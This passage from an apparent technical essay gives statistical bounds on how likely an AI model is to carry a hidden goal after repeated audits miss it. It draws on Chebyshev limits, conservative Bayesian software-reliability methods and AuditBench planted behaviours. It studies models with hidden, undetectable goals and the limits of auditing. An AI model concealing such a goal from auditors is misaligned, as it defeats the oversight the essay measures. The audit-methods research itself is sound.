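Auditors who have run every method on the same planted goals can count the goals that every method missed, so they do not need these limits. The limits are useful when the rates for different pairs of methods come from different studies. Those rates may contradict one another, so that no set of pattern probabilities fits them all. With many methods, even checking for a contradiction can take more computation than is practical.

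### Average and correlation for repeated looks

For repeated runs of one method, auditors can reasonably make the stronger assumption, as in the beta model, that misses cluster only because the detection probability θ varies between goals. Let μ be the mean of θ over goals and σ² = ρμ(1 − μ) its variance.

These two numbers limit the undetectable share, u, without any assumption about the distribution of θ. If a share u of goals has θ = 0, the other goals must have an average θ of μ/(1 − u) to bring the overall mean to μ. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the mean of θ² over all goals is at least

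(1 − u) × [μ/(1 − u)]² = μ²/(1 − u)

The mean of θ² is also equal to σ² + μ². Combining the two and rearranging gives

u ≤ σ² / (σ² + μ²)

This is a case of the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie a given distance or more below its mean. Here the distance is μ, because undetectable goals lie at zero. Equality holds only when all the detectable goals are equally easy to find, as in the shared-state model. In the running example, μ is 0.35 and ρ is about 0.06, so u can be at most 0.10, the share the shared-state example assumed.

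A similar argument gives an upper limit on M after any number of looks. For a single goal, the probability of n misses is (1 − θ)ⁿ. One can draw a parabola that meets this curve at θ = 0, touches it at θ = 0.389, and never goes below it between 0 and 1. M is the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ over all goals, so it cannot exceed the parabola's average, which depends only on the mean and variance of θ. In the shared-state example, every goal has a θ of either 0 or 0.389, where the two curves are equal, so M reaches this limit.

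A second parabola gives the lower limit. It meets the curve at θ = 1, touches it at one other point, and lies below it everywhere else. M reaches this limit when some goals are always found on the first look and the rest are all equally hard to find. With ρ = 0.06, about 3% of goals would be of the first kind and the rest would have θ = 0.33. The table gives both limits for several correlations, with the average detection probability fixed at 0.35.

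| Miss correlation ρ | Highest possible u | M after 16 looks | Probability that the goal is present after 16 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.025% |
| 0.02 | 3.6% | 0.0012 to 0.037 | 0.03% to 0.9% |
| 0.06 | 10% | 0.0016 to 0.10 | 0.04% to 2.4% |
| 0.12 | 18% | 0.0026 to 0.18 | 0.06% to 4.4% |
| 0.54 | 50% | 0.047 to 0.50 | 1.2% to 11% |

The last two correlations are the lower limits calculated earlier for *AuditBench*. With ρ = 0.06, the highest M is about sixty times the lowest, and the beta model's 0.010 lies between them. More looks would bring the lowest M down towards zero but barely change the highest. To guarantee a probability below 1% after sixteen misses, an auditor would need a correlation under about 0.022.

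Measuring more of the distribution's shape can tighten the limit on u. If auditors also knew the averages of θ³ and θ⁴ exactly, and these matched the beta model with ρ = 0.06, the highest possible u would fall from 10% to 1.8%. If the averages matched the shared-state model instead, the highest possible u would stay at 10%. Estimating these averages requires a great many planted goals and at least four looks at each.

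### Errors in the measured correlation

The limits in the table assume that μ and ρ are known, but auditors have to estimate both. Suppose the shared-state example is correct and auditors take sixteen looks at each of 100 distinct planted goals. Their estimate of ρ would usually fall between about 0.02 and 0.10. If they allow for any true ρ in that interval, the highest possible u rises from 10% to 16%, and the probability that the goal is present could be anywhere from 0.03% to 3.8%. Error in μ widens the range slightly.

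With only 14 goals, the number of behaviours in *AuditBench*, the interval for ρ would run from zero to about 0.16, and the upper limit on the probability of a goal would be 5.4%. Taking two looks instead of sixteen at each of 100 goals would require less work but be even less precise. The interval would reach about 0.26, and the upper limit would be 7.5%.

An estimated correlation close to zero needs particular care because the sample may have missed the undetectable goals. If 3% of goals are undetectable, a random sample of 50 contains none of them 22% of the time. In that case, if the other goals are about equally hard to find, the estimate will be close to zero, and the usual margin of error will be too narrow because it depends on the variation within the sample.

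Auditors with sixteen results for each goal can do better by counting the goals that all sixteen looks missed. In the earlier example, ten such goals out of 100 gave an interval for M of 0.05 to 0.18. Its upper end is close to the Chebyshev limit after allowing for sampling error, and its lower end is far higher. The count also gives an upper limit for any longer series of looks, since M can only fall as looks are added. The Chebyshev limit is therefore most useful when a study publishes only an average and a correlation, or when auditors have taken only a few looks at each goal.

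### A worst-case prior for dependent tests

Some assessors have good reason to think their tests are independent but cannot be certain. Conservative Bayesian inference, which engineers developed for safety-critical software, lets them use that belief without treating it as fact. They state only the beliefs that evidence can support, such as 75% confidence that a failure rate is below some level. Many prior distributions are consistent with those beliefs, and the assessors report the least favourable conclusion that any of them would give.

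Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, apply this to software such as a nuclear reactor's protection system. Their example uses a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, which comes from a safety system at the British power station Sizewell B. All the tests so far have succeeded, and the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the software meets the target.

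They describe the tests with a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters: x, the probability that a test fails, and λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability that n tests all succeed is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, and the probability of n successes is 1 − x for any n.

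Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who assigns a 5% probability to positive dependence between tests and another 5% to negative dependence. The worst-case prior places the 5% for positive dependence on software that narrowly misses the target and whose tests are fully dependent. Such software is almost certain to pass any number of tests. Under this prior, the assessor's confidence that the software meets the target at first grows nearly as fast as it would under independence, but then peaks and falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate. Salako and Zhao prove that this fall eventually happens with any nonzero probability of positive dependence, while the probability of negative dependence makes almost no difference.

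*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), a follow-up, shows the effect with simpler beliefs. In its example, an assessor is 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands. With a 5% doubt about positive dependence, the paper's formula gives the following confidence that the software meets the target of one failure in 10,000 demands.

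| Tests, all successful | Cautious confidence that the software meets the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 35,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |

Passing the early tests raises confidence, because software that is clearly too unreliable would probably fail them. But software that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests. A perfect record that long is unlikely even for good software, so it begins to suggest that the tests cannot reveal failures. For example, the tests may all be too easy, or the program that checks the results may miss failures.

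A few failures can eventually make the assessor more confident than a perfect record would. Fully dependent tests either all succeed or all fail, so a mixture of results rules out full dependence. Further successes then raise the assessor's confidence in the software again, although it takes many of them to make up for the failures.

### From software tests to audits

In an audit, a look corresponds to a software test, and finding the goal corresponds to a failure. If the model has no hidden goal, the detection probability is exactly zero, because auditors clear every false alarm. Every look at a goal-free model is therefore clean with probability one, however many there are, whereas software with a small but positive failure rate becomes less likely to pass every test as the number of tests grows.

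Salako and Zhao remark that some prior belief in fault-free software weakens their result, and the follow-up calculates by how much. With such a belief, confidence rises to a limit instead of peaking and then falling. An assessor who is 70% confident that the software has no faults, with a 5% doubt about positive dependence, would approach 93% confidence that it meets the target. The auditor in the running example starts with an 80% probability that there is no goal, so clean looks can only raise that probability.

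Suppose that, if a goal is present, there is a 5% chance that the looks are fully dependent and a 95% chance that they are independent. The detection probability is 0.35 in both cases. After sixteen looks,

M = 0.95 × 0.65¹⁶ + 0.05 × 0.65 ≈ 0.0335

The probability that the goal is present is then 0.8%, compared with 0.025% if independence were certain. The 5% chance of full dependence accounts for 97% of M, so further looks can barely reduce M. A shared-state model gives the same result if its undetectable share is 3.25%, which is the 5% chance of full dependence multiplied by the 65% chance that the first look misses.

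This calculation applies the doubt only to models that have a goal. Salako and Zhao apply their doubt to all cases together, and the worst-case prior then assigns all of it to the unfavourable cases. For an audit, that would mean a 5% probability that the model has a goal and the looks are fully dependent, which is a quarter of the 20% prior probability that it has a goal. The table compares the two readings.

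| Doubt about independence | Probability of a goal after 16 misses, if the doubt applies only to models with a goal | The same, if the worst case assigns all the doubt to models with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 0.19% | 0.83% |
| 5% | 0.83% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 14% |

The probability falls below 1% only if the auditor's doubt is below about 6% on the first reading, or 1.2% on the second. A statement such as "we are 95% sure that the runs are independent" is therefore too vague to use unless the auditor also says whether the 95% refers to all models or only to those with a hidden goal.

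The analogy with software has a more serious limit. An auditor needs to tell a model without a hidden goal from a model whose goal no search can find, although both have a detection probability of zero. A software engineer has no such need, because software that never fails meets its reliability target even if it contains a fault. If auditors state no belief about how detectable a goal would be, the worst-case prior makes every goal undetectable, and the probability of a hidden goal stays at 20% after sixteen failed searches.

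In the Klotz model, each test depends directly only on the one before it, whereas repeated audits all share the same goal. With a correlation of 0.06 between successive tests, the model gives an M of 0.0016 after sixteen tests, equal to the lowest value in the Chebyshev range for that correlation. The model gives cautious conclusions only because it allows a small chance of complete dependence. An auditor who fitted a single moderate value of λ to test results and left out that chance would get an optimistic answer.

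### Are worst-case priors too pessimistic?

Worst-case priors can require far more testing than ordinary ones. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many failure-free tests would justify a 99% probability that software handles its next 46 demands correctly. A uniform prior for the failure rate requires 4,602 tests. If the assessor specifies only how much probability the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges, the worst case requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges' boundaries.

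If the assessor specifies only two ranges and a single test fails, the worst-case probability of future success is zero, no matter how many other tests succeed. Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find this too conservative but call that reaction "misguided", because they think the result shows what is still possible given the assessor's stated beliefs. The assessor can improve the result by finding evidence for more detailed beliefs. As the detail increases, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

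That is a good reply if the purpose is to test a claim of safety, but the worst-case figure is still not a best estimate. Salako and Muhammad say that worst-case priors do not represent the assessor's actual beliefs. The least favourable prior also depends on the claim and on the results so far, so a prior that is cautious for one decision may not be cautious for another.

Salako and Muhammad contrast this approach with robust Bayesian analysis, which reports both the highest and lowest answers the evidence allows. For most audits, reporting both seems better. In the running example with a 5% doubt stated for all models, the probability of a goal after sixteen misses could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.9%. A reader who saw only the higher figure could not tell whether it reflected weak searches or a lack of evidence about their dependence.

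Planted goals can supply some of that evidence. In *AuditBench*, the default agent found Defer-To-Users in some runs and missed it in others, so those runs did not all repeat one another. Enough results like this would justify a much lower probability that runs are fully dependent when the agent searches for goals it sometimes finds. They would not lower that probability for goals it never finds, because sixteen misses look the same whether the runs are copies of one another or independent attempts to find something undetectable.
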